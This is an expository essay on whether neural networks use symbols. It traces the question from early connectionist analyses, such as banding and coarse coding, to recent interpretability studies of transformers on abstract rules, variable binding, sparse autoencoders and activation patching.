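Coarse coding is an odd argument against symbols, because a pattern can be a symbol even if it identifies something only through the overlap of its parts. In the standard computer code for text, the letter "A" is 01000001. Each of those bits has the same value in many other characters, and only the eight together identify "A", yet a letter in a computer is a clear case of a symbol. The names in the kinship problem work in the same way, since the gender bit is the same for six people in each family.

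One could go further and call finding the overlap symbolic, since a database program does it whenever someone asks for all the men who are parents of Victoria. On this view, Piercey and Dawson's own account of the network describes a small symbolic program, and their evidence supports Berkeley.

But the network has no lists of people to compare. Each output unit produces one bit of the answer, and some may need very little information. Band A of unit 5 contains exactly the questions with male answers, so the output unit for gender could in principle rely on unit 5 alone. No unit has to find the one person who fits all four bands. The overlap correctly describes the information in the hidden layer, but the researcher is the one who works it out.

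Overlap is also a poor substitute for combination in Touretzky and Pomerleau's sense, because it ignores order. The men who are parents of Victoria are the same people as the parents of Victoria who are men, but "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" mean different things. Piercey and Dawson cite Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that "has a handle" describes cups but is not a part of the symbol CUP. Similarly, being male and being a parent of Victoria are facts about Christopher, not parts from which the network builds an expression.

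Changing "father" to "mother" changes the band of only one hidden unit, which looks more like replacing one symbol with another, but the resemblance doesn't hold across all the questions about mothers. Of the six in each family, questions about the mothers of Victoria and James put unit 5 in band H, while questions about the mothers of Arthur, Jennifer, Colin and Charlotte put it in band F. So unit 5 has one band for every kind of male relative but no single band for "mother". A classical symbol for "mother" would be the same whoever's mother the question was about. Here the band depends on the context, as Smolensky expected of subsymbols.

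Much of the dispute is over which definition of "symbol" to use, and no further analysis of either network could settle that. Berkeley and his critics agree that bands can denote things, that the output units combine them numerically, and that bands fail the strict definition. The strict definition is more useful here because some networks might meet it and others fail. The broad one admits almost any unit whose activity carries information, so calling a band a symbol in that sense adds little to saying that it has an interpretation.

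The dispute involves a factual question, which is whether the network can reuse its bands in new combinations. Piercey and Dawson could have left out the question about Victoria's father for one family and checked whether the network answered it from what it had learned about the other five. Their code also allows a harder test, because no family has the code 111. Units 1, 2, 3 and 5 ignore the family, so they would probably respond to a question about this seventh family as they do to the others, and the network might well find the right position in the tree. It is less likely to produce the right family code, because units 0 and 4 could produce activities outside all their bands, and the training did not train the output units to turn those into 111. A classical program would copy the family's name from the question to the answer, whether or not it had seen the name before.

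## Modern language models: mechanisms described as symbolic

Modern language models can often copy unfamiliar items much as a classical program would. A large model given the fragments "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe" usually continues with "ks", although the fragments are random and nothing in its training links them. In 2025, two research groups traced how transformers, the networks behind these models, perform such tasks. Both described what they found as a form of symbol processing.

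### Vectors and attention heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, like the activation pattern of an older network's hidden units. Each of the transformer's layers adds something to these vectors, and researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream. Each layer contains ordinary hidden units, which work on one token at a time, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The values carry the information to be moved, and the queries and keys determine how much of it comes from each token. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then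 turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 3, 1 and 1 become about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Finally, it uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by trained weights, and adds the result to the token's residual stream.

The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about A to the vector of the next token, B. When A appears again, a head in the second layer finds the vector with this information and copies B from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that ablating such heads in a small transformer impairs its ability to learn from examples in the text. But an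 induction head can't complete "ks ixe", because neither token has appeared earlier in the text.

### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that language models use to reason abstractly. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and an incomplete third. Under the rule ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The tokens were random, and no two examples in a prompt shared any. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

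Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head, which work one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each complete example. They attend to the earlier token that matches it and pass on that token's place in the example rather than its identity. "Same as the first" amounts to the variable A, and "same as the second" to B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third tokens of the complete examples and predict which variable comes next.
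3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the token that has this variable in the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

The main evidence comes from patching, which means replacing part of a network's activity with activity from another input. Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | Complete examples | Incomplete example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
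| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The third tokens and the answers are the same in both prompts. Suppose a researcher takes a head's output at the third tokens of the ABB prompt and puts it into the ABA prompt. If the output encodes only the token, nothing should change. If it encodes the variable, the model should shift towards treating the ABA prompt as ABB and answering "ixe". Yang and colleagues measured the shift as

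s = (x′ − k′) − (x − k),

where k and x are the model's scores (logits) for "ks" and "ixe" before the swap, and k′ and x′ are the scores after it.

A fairly small set of early heads had significant effects. The largest effects were around 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 1.65. A single head therefore changes the answer only slightly, and the mechanism depends on many heads together. Ablation confirmed that these heads are necessary. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the low-scoring heads from the same layers, or almost all heads when choosing at random, to get the same result.

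They also trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time using outputs from symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% using those from symbolic induction heads. The outputs still contained some information about particular tokens, so they were not purely abstract.

Whether the heads encode variables is less clear. With only two rules, the third token is an A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a head that signals "this is an A" looks the same as one that signals "the rule is ABA" or "copy the first token". The symbolic induction heads also largely coincide with heads that other researchers had already found to produce "function vectors", which summarise the task that a prompt's examples define. The correlation between the two measures was 0.86, compared with 0.11 for ordinary induction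 heads. Such a summary would be enough to solve these prompts.

Yang and colleagues used longer rules, such as ABCB, to find out how symbolic induction heads select the tokens they attend to. The heads' queries and keys reflected a token's position within its example more than the variable before it. Selecting by position looks more like checking what filled the last place in earlier examples than matching one string of symbols against another.

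The three kinds of head appeared in all the other models tested from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, the same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, but often with different heads. For symbolic induction heads, scores on synonyms and antonyms were negatively correlated (−0.63). If the model has a general routine for variables, different heads carry it out for different relations.

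### What the mechanism depends on

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB, with one complete example in each prompt. Their standard transformer had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model, in which Yang and colleagues, including Webb, had found no significant symbol abstraction heads. After training, Li and Webb's transformer had three, all in the first layer, so GPT-2's size cannot have prevented such heads from forming.

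The other two kinds of head did not appear. Instead, the network gradually rearranged the vector at the end of the prompt, in a way that depended on the rule, until the right token was in the part that determines the output. A network can therefore apply such a rule without the full three-stage mechanism.

Li and Webb measured how far a network relied on an abstract code. They averaged the vectors at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the vector in a new prompt. Their measure, which they call the flip rate, is how often this changed the answer to the one the other rule would give.

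| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |

These figures are from when each network first reached 95% accuracy. With much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply even for the small vocabularies. Networks in the 1990s usually had vocabularies of a few dozen words, which may be one reason they often failed to learn general rules. Blank and colleagues' network, which could not recognise the repetition in "jane see jane", had only 26 words.

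In a harder test, Li and Webb gave some tokens only the role of A during training and others only the role of B, then tested them with the roles reversed. This is like testing a network on "Mary loves John" when "John" has only ever been a subject. Chalmers's test of active and passive sentences almost certainly did not do this. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if every token had been tied to one role, but networks with larger vocabularies passed.

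That success is hard to reconcile with the flip rate, which fell from 98% to nearly zero as the share of tied tokens rose to 100%. If the networks that passed the reversed test were among those with low flip rates, they applied the rule without the code that Li and Webb consider symbolic.

Li and Webb concluded that varied data, rather than architecture, produces symbolic mechanisms. Even a network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, although they had to add the difference to its whole hidden pattern because it has no separate vector for each token. The result shows that the network encodes the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are, but not that it has variables. Li and Webb accept that its mechanism is unknown.

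Their finding also supports part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's case, because the same architecture can end up with or without the abstract code. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that the classical theory has the same problem, since representations made of parts do not guarantee systematicity either.

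### Following a chain of variables

A network that runs programs has to store which value belongs to which variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to do this. Each program had 16 assignments and a query. A shortened one might be "k=2, d=7, j=k, b=j, w=j, #w:", where "#w:" is the query for the value of w. The answer is 2, because w=j, j=k and k=2. The chains had up to four steps, and the other lines were distractors.

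The network learned in three stages, which also appeared in five further runs with different starting weights:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | usually answer with the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99% | follow the chain |

The shortcut in the second stage worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top of a program.

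To trace the number through the trained network, Wu and colleagues changed it at the start of the chain, for example from k=2 to k=3, and then copied single vectors from the changed run into the original run. If the answer became 3, that vector had been carrying the number. In programs where the shortcut fails, the number moved along the right-hand sides of the lines in the chain. It would go from the "2" in "k=2" to the "k" in "j=k", then to the "j" in "w=j", and then to the query. One head in the eighth layer helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately.

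The network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers mostly moved the number straight to the end of the program. As a result, the network often got such programs wrong if they were much shorter or longer than those in training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the use of several different mechanisms in parallel as a difference between language models and human thinkers.

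Wu and colleagues then looked for the binding, the link between a variable and its value. They applied principal component analysis to the vectors on the right-hand sides of the lines, and used classifiers to pick out ten components that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Bullinaria's experience with random groups is a reason to distrust directions chosen this way. But Wu and colleagues also swapped only these components between programs, and the output changed as expected in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) similarly reports tight clusters for each variable whatever the surrounding code, but a classifier had selected the dimensions for that plot too, so the clusters alone are weaker evidence than the swaps.

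The vector for the "2" in "k=2" contains both the name k and the number 2, in different components. Each line of the program has its own vector, so the values of k and d do not get mixed up. This avoids the confusion between beliefs that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in units such as "John as agent".

A classical program might instead keep a table of all its variables. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to read such a table from the vector at the end of each line, but even in the best layer the classifiers identified only 31% of the values. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs, but that can't be quite right, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vectors on the assignment lines cannot depend on which variable the last line asks about, so they must support an answer about any variable. The classifiers' failure shows only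 that the network does not collect all the values in one place in an easily readable form.

When Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number pairings out of training, the network did as well as before. It also handled chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. If those programs also had 16 assignments, the longest chains were an easier test than they seem, because a 13-step chain that starts after the second line has to start on the third or fourth, and the program can contain at most four numbers. Such a chain also needs more moves than the network has layers, so the network cannot be following it one step per layer. The results for chains of intermediate length are better evidence of a general method.

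*Assign and Add* (2026) extends this work to programs in which a network must look up variables and then do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division. The network could add plain numbers almost perfectly while it was still learning to look up variables.

Binding can be harder to find in models trained on ordinary text. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) used prompts giving the cities where two people live, followed by a question about one of them. In Pythia 1B, a small language model, a search for binding heads found five that mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. They gave the right city only slightly more attention than the wrong one. Pythia was also poor at the task, so it may have had little binding to find. The result is a reason not to infer what a head does from where it attends, but this concern applies less to Yang and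 colleagues, who chose their heads by the effects of patching.

### Words and their roles in larger models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made the broadest claim. Smolensky is one of the group, and they tested whether trained networks use something like his tensor products, which combine a pattern for each word with a pattern for its role. Their formula for a whole sentence is

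E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch and shift the result to fit the network. They fitted this formula to the vectors of seven language models, then put its output in place of the models' own vectors. The models' behaviour stayed largely the same.

The formula also let them edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they could move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended output 90% of the time. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's vectors, but changing its role also required editing the vectors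 of many other tokens, so information about roles is spread across more tokens than information about words.

A model might still have an unrelated code for each pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairings out when they fitted the formula. If the codes were unrelated, the formula would place the words in the missing pairings correctly only by chance, or one time in six with three pairings missing. It did much better in nearly every case, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. These pairings were probably in the models' training data, so the test shows how the models encode sentences, not how well they handle new ones.

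### Classical, an implementation or neither

The newer studies have better evidence than the logic network that the order they found is real and that the network uses it.

| | Logic network | Llama-3.1 70B | Program network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 hidden units | 5,120 attention heads | 96 attention heads |
| Order | bands that matched parts of rules | similar outputs for the same rule, whatever the tokens | separate components for names and numbers |
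| Interventions | lesions with disputed results | patching and ablation | patching and swaps of components |
| New items | none in the original analysis | new tokens, for the classifier | new pairings and longer chains |

Whether the mechanisms are symbolic still depends on the standard used. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) sets out three requirements from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of connectionism. An operation on a variable must be definable without mentioning the variable's value, it must work the same way for every value, and its output must make it possible to recover which value belongs to which variable. The program network comes close to meeting all three if the vectors on its lines count as output, since they contain both name and number. The logic network meets none, because it can only judge conclusions about four fixed letters.

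Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked for rules that apply to expressions of any length, but the variables in both 2025 studies only ever stand for a single token or digit. McCoy and colleagues came closer when they moved whole relative clauses from the object of a sentence to its subject, with 96% accuracy. However, they edited many pairings of words and roles one by one, so the result does not show that the model handles a clause as a single part.

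Yang and colleagues see their results as support for both sides. In their view, networks do not need built-in machinery for symbols, contrary to Marcus, but seem to acquire abstract reasoning only by developing symbol processing, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. The "only" is too strong, because Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new prompts with a flip rate of just 5%.

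Millière, the philosopher who co-wrote the program study, rejects the choice that Fodor and Pylyshyn offered. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, he argues that modern networks compute over representations with constituent structure but do not merely implement a classical architecture, because they combine distributed vectors instead of joining discrete symbols. A classicist could reply, as Aydede did about Pollack's compressed sentences, that a system whose operations respond to constituents is classical whatever its symbols are made of. Millière's position is strongest where the symbolic description fails to predict what the network does. The program network's shortcut is one such case, since a classical account of how to follow a chain of variables would not include it.

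McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They point out that their edits worked only 90% of the time, but the failures could come from flaws in their formula as well as from the models. Another of their results seems more direct. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the final full stop. It was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's version of them, which suggests that the formula had made more exact a structure that was only approximate in the model. But the formula received the sentence itself as input, so it could also have restored words missing from the model's vector.

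In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Webb and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about what such networks imply for human minds. They argue that symbols remain useful for describing the problems that minds solve, such as grammar and logic. But they think systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence that minds solve these problems with symbols, because neural networks now behave in similar ways. Settling the question would require a better understanding of the mechanisms, and they note that the circuits found so far often stop working after small changes to a prompt's wording.

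The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think, they probably do so purely by association. The ABA task is a problem for this view, because the model copies the right token even though "ks" and "ixe" are random tokens with no useful association between them. A defender could answer that copying a token is not thinking, and that any thoughts the model has are associative even though some of the mechanisms beneath them are not. That would make the attention heads irrelevant to whether the model thinks in symbols, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn considered neurons irrelevant to psychology.

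## Old methods and their modern counterparts

Much of the evidence about language models comes from patching, which closely resembles a procedure in Mozer and Smolensky's 1989 paper *Skeletonization*. The procedure scores each unit by how much worse the network would do without it. Cluster trees and band plots also have modern counterparts, which differ from the originals in more than scale.

### Cluster trees and sparse autoencoders

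At any level of a cluster tree, each activation pattern belongs to exactly one branch. A sparse autoencoder also works on whole patterns, but it describes each one as a sum of several items from a learned dictionary. Like Pollack's RAAM, it learns to reproduce its input, but its hidden layer is much wider than the input rather than narrow, and only a few hidden units may be active at once.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe the computation in two steps:

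f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is an activation pattern from the language model, f lists how strongly each dictionary item is present, and x̂ is the reconstructed pattern. The function σ never gives a negative value, and each column of W₂ is one item. Training typically reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty that grows as more items become active, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some autoencoders have no penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest items.

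An invented example with three units shows how the result differs from a tree:

| Word and position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boy", first in sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "boy", last in sentence | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "girl", first in sentence | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "girl", last in sentence | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The two patterns for "boy" are 1.00 apart, and the two for first position are 1.41 apart. A tree therefore has a branch for each word and splits each branch by position, much as Elman's tree did, but has no branch for "first in sentence". A dictionary can have one item for each word and one for each position, so that every pattern is the sum of two items. Strengths cannot be negative, so unit 3 needs a separate item for each direction, which makes four items for three units. Sun and colleagues found many such opposite pairs among the most frequently active items in Gemma 2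 2B, a small language model from Google.

With only four patterns, an autoencoder could just as well store each pattern whole. But for 1,000 words in ten positions, storing each pattern whole would take 10,000 items, while 1,010 are enough if each pattern is the sum of a word part and a position part.

Sun and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 items. They surveyed the items active on more than a tenth of tokens and found that some tracked the distance from the start of the sentence and others tracked the part of speech. Elman's tree also separated nouns from verbs, but it did so by dividing all the patterns into two branches. In the autoencoder, an item for a part of speech can be active at the same time as items for position or topic.

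Other items stood for different ideas in different texts, as Smolensky expected of subsymbols. One pair of opposite items seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such pairs as it wrote, and used another language model to judge which side of the pair the new text matched. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found no clear match in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts.

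Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, stay closer to the older methods. They look for "chunks", states to which a group of units keeps returning, and find them in three ways:

- For a small network, they cluster each unit's activity separately and write every hidden pattern as a string of cluster numbers. They then merge strings that often follow one another.
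- If they know where a word or concept occurs, they average the patterns for it, as Elman did, and keep only the units whose activity stays close to the average. A new pattern belongs to the chunk if it lies within a set distance of that average.
- If they have no labels, they learn a dictionary in which every observed pattern should closely resemble at least one entry.

The last method has a dictionary but matches each pattern to a single entry, so it is a form of clustering.

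Wu, Alaniz and colleagues also replaced hidden states in a small recurrent network that had learned to predict the next letter in strings of Es with "ABCD" repeatedly inserted. When they paired the hidden state for A with the letter B, the state for B with C, or the state for C with D, the network predicted C, D or E respectively, as it would in a real "ABCD". This is weak evidence about the hidden state, because the input letter B, C or D is enough on its own to determine the next letter. They report more generally that artificially inducing a chunk changes whether a network produces the associated concept.

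### Bands, ranges and signs

Banding analysis starts from the bands and looks for what their inputs share. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, work in the opposite direction. They start with texts that people have already labelled, such as news stories about sport or business, and compute the range of a neuron's activity for each label:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activity for texts with that label. The activities for one label roughly follow a bell curve, so the range covers nearly 99% of them. The curve describes how activities vary across texts, whereas in a value unit it is the activation function.

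Unlike bands, these ranges can overlap. If business stories have a mean activity of 2.0 and science stories 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.4, the ranges run from 1.0 to 3.0 and from 2.0 to 4.0, so an activity of 2.5 fits both labels.

How much the ranges overlap depends on the model. In BERT, a language model that had been trained further to assign the labels, 86% of comparisons between encyclopedia topics showed an overlap below 25%. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such training, only 27% did. Finding categories in hidden units is less surprising when they were also in the training targets, as the connectives were in the logic network.

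Haider and colleagues then set neurons to zero, but only when their activity was in the range for one label. They did this to half the neurons in a layer of GPT-2, which had also been trained to sort texts into 14 topics. Accuracy fell by 78 percentage points on the target topic and by 1.5 on the other topics. Setting the same neurons to zero for every text lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target topic and by 15 on the others.

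Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims* (2026), reduces each dimension of a token's vector to two bands, positive and negative. His procedure has four steps:

1. Run every token in the model's vocabulary through the model by itself and record the signs in its vector at one layer.
2. Choose 50 tokens from a category, such as animals.
3. For each dimension, let p be the share of these tokens with a positive sign and q the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is (1 + p − q)/2 or (1 − p + q)/2, whichever is larger. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the score is 0.80. If they are equal, it is 0.5.
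4. Keep the dimensions that score at least 0.75, along with the sign that is typical of the category. The score of a new token is the share of these dimensions on which it has the typical sign.

Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models. The best single dimension for each category scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on average. The combined scores separated members from other tokens with an average accuracy between 0.975 and 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is large-scale coarse coding. A typical sign can have exceptions, unlike a definite feature.

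Nalagatla ran two checks that many of the older studies lacked. He repeated the search with random sets of 50 tokens, much as Bullinaria had tried discriminant analysis on random groups, and every real category scored higher than nearly all of the random sets. He also tested models with random weights, where the scores of single dimensions fell to between 0.60 and 0.68.

For tokens on their own, the method also outperformed a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 items, averaging 0.952 against 0.824 for the autoencoder's best single item. That comparison is uneven because the method used about 200 dimensions and the autoencoder only one item. A classifier trained on 20 items scored 0.958.

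The model also seems to use these signs. When Nalagatla reversed a category's signs in Qwen 3.5-4B, a language model from Alibaba, the logits for words in that category fell by 10 to 14. Reversing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. The drop appeared only when about 200 to 500 of the category's dimensions were reversed together.

### What a unit does for the output

Even a clearly labelled unit may have little effect on the output. In 1989, Sanger proposed measuring a hidden unit's contribution to an output unit as

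c = w · a · sign,

where a is the hidden unit's activity, w is the weight between the two units, and the sign is positive if the output should be on and negative if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards its target. A large weight matters little if the hidden unit is barely active, and a high activity matters little if the weight is small.

Sanger tried the method on a small version of NETtalk. Each combination of input, hidden unit and output unit had its own contribution, so he grouped the contributions by hidden unit or by output unit and applied principal component analysis to one group at a time.

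Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, extended this to networks that add hidden units as they learn. In such networks, the inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so the hidden units account for only part of each output. They therefore included the contributions of every unit that feeds an output. They trained three networks on a version of exclusive-or with 100 inputs, spread over the four quarters of a square. The networks reached different solutions, but in all three the contributions formed four groups of 25, one for each quarter.

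One drawback of multiplying by the sign of the target is that a network does not receive the target when it produces an answer. Shultz and Elman also found that, on a harder task, the sign hid part of the networks' solution. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) left the sign out in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*.

Bullinaria used contributions to predict the effects of damage. If one contribution is larger than the total of all contributions to an output, including the output's threshold, removing it reverses the sign of the total and usually the answer. In a simple model, every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network was as small as possible, but none did when it had more than 150 hidden units.

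Mozer and Smolensky measured the whole network's error instead. The relevance of unit i is

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the error over the training set. Measuring this directly takes a separate run through the training set for each unit. To avoid that, they imagined multiplying the unit's activity by a coefficient α, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one. The slope of the error at α = 1 gives an estimate,

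ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ,

and a procedure like back-propagation computes it for all units together.

Mozer and Smolensky tested their estimate of a hidden unit's relevance on a network that had to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. This is the right order, because the rule alone gives the correct answer for 15 of the 16 inputs. But when they used the squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher. The slope of the squared error almost vanishes when an output is close to its target, and the network learned the exception last.

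They then used relevance to prune networks, repeatedly training a network and removing its least relevant unit. In one task, a network had to sort trains using seven features, although two suitable features were enough. Pruning found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

### One example, computed both ways

Patching, or activation patching, changes an activity from a to a + δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write its exact effect on a measure M of the output as

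Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of M at the original activity:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ.

If patching sets a unit's activity to zero and measures the change in error, the exact effect is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance for that input, and attribution patching gives their estimate of it. Both methods estimate the effect because exact patching takes more computation as the number of components tested grows.

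Suppose two hidden units feed a logistic output unit with a target of 1 and a bias of −2. Unit 1 has an activity of 0.8 and a weight of 5, and unit 2 has an activity of 0.5 and a weight of 2. Their contributions are 4 and 1, so the output's sum is 3, its activity is 0.953 and its error is 0.047. The logistic curve's slope there is 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045. The estimated effect of any change is this slope times the amount the change lowers the sum.

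| Change | New sum | New error | Exact effect | Estimate from slope | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove unit 1 (0.8 to 0) | −1 | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.181 | 0.508 |
| remove unit 2 (0.5 to 0) | 2 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| give unit 1 its activity for another input (0.8 to 0.4) | 1 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.090 | 0.172 |

The two removals give each unit's relevance for this input, and the last row is what is now called patching. The slope ranks the two units correctly but gives only about a quarter of the effect of removing unit 1, because the curve is nearly flat at a sum of 3 and much steeper at lower sums. The corrected estimate adds a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains M's second derivatives. Zhang and Wang propose this correction for language models.

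If M is the output unit's sum instead of the error, the slope gives the exact effect of removing a unit. Removing unit 1 lowers the sum by 4, which is its contribution. Sanger's measure is therefore a special case of both kinds of patching, in which nothing nonlinear lies between the unit and the measurement.

Mozer and Smolensky already knew that even a large input has little effect on a unit near the flat ends of its activation curve. *AtP* (2024) describes a similar problem for attribution patching when attention weights are close to 0 or 1. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between exact and estimated effects (R² = 0.27).

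Swapping in a unit's activity from another input also measures something different from removing the unit. Suppose unit 1 had an activity of 0.8 for every input. Removing it would still raise the error by 0.684, but swapping would change nothing, because the unit carries no information about the input. Mozer and Smolensky noted that a bias could replace such a unit, but its relevance score under their method would still be high. Swapping a whole state also requires no fitted direction, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, so it avoids the problem Bullinaria found with discriminant analysis.

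### What modern authors cite

The modern papers closest to these older methods do not cite them. Of the modern methods, Haider and colleagues' ranges are the most similar to Berkeley's bands, but their paper cites nothing by Berkeley, Dawson, Sanger, Mozer or Elman. Nalagatla cites nothing from before 2015. Zhang and Wang trace activation patching to papers from 2021 and 2023, and attribution patching to a 2023 article by Neel Nanda. They do not mention Sanger or Mozer and Smolensky in their discussion of related work.

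Three papers are a small sample, and some modern authors know the older literature. Smolensky helped write the 2026 study of tensor products in language models, and Yang and colleagues relate their attention heads to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Modern authors seem to remember the debate about symbols better than the methods.

The missing citations do not show that anyone borrowed the ideas without credit. Estimating an effect from a slope is a natural step for anyone who uses back-propagation. Mozer and Smolensky report that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections.

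Haider and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to neuroscience. They credit Olshausen and Field, who asked in 1997 whether the visual cortex uses a sparse code with an "overcomplete" set of elements, meaning more elements than the input has dimensions. Olshausen also co-authored a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers. Dictionaries larger than the layer were therefore new to the study of hidden units, though the idea already existed.

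Swapping internal states between inputs was a bigger change. The older researchers removed units, shrank weights and compared patterns, but none of the 1980s and 1990s studies described here copied part of the hidden pattern for one input into the pattern for another. Elman could have tested how his network kept track of singular and plural subjects by swapping only the second principal component.

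## Which old objections still apply

At least five of the objections that critics raised against the early studies also apply to today's better tools, including sparse autoencoders and patching. Recent work has tested each of these objections.

### Order that training did not produce

Rosenberg found much of his network's vowel chart in English spelling, and Kolen found clusters in a recurrent network with random weights. Order in hidden units may therefore come from the data or the architecture rather than from learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with random ones, a comparison missing from the NETtalk papers. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random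 weights.

One version of the model had every weight replaced with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. The control was the trained model, given a new random vector each time a token appeared.

The researchers then took 100 items from each autoencoder's dictionary. A larger language model wrote a description of each item based on examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens in other examples had actually activated the item. In the larger Pythia models, these judgments were about as accurate for random weights as for trained ones. For the control, accuracy was close to chance.

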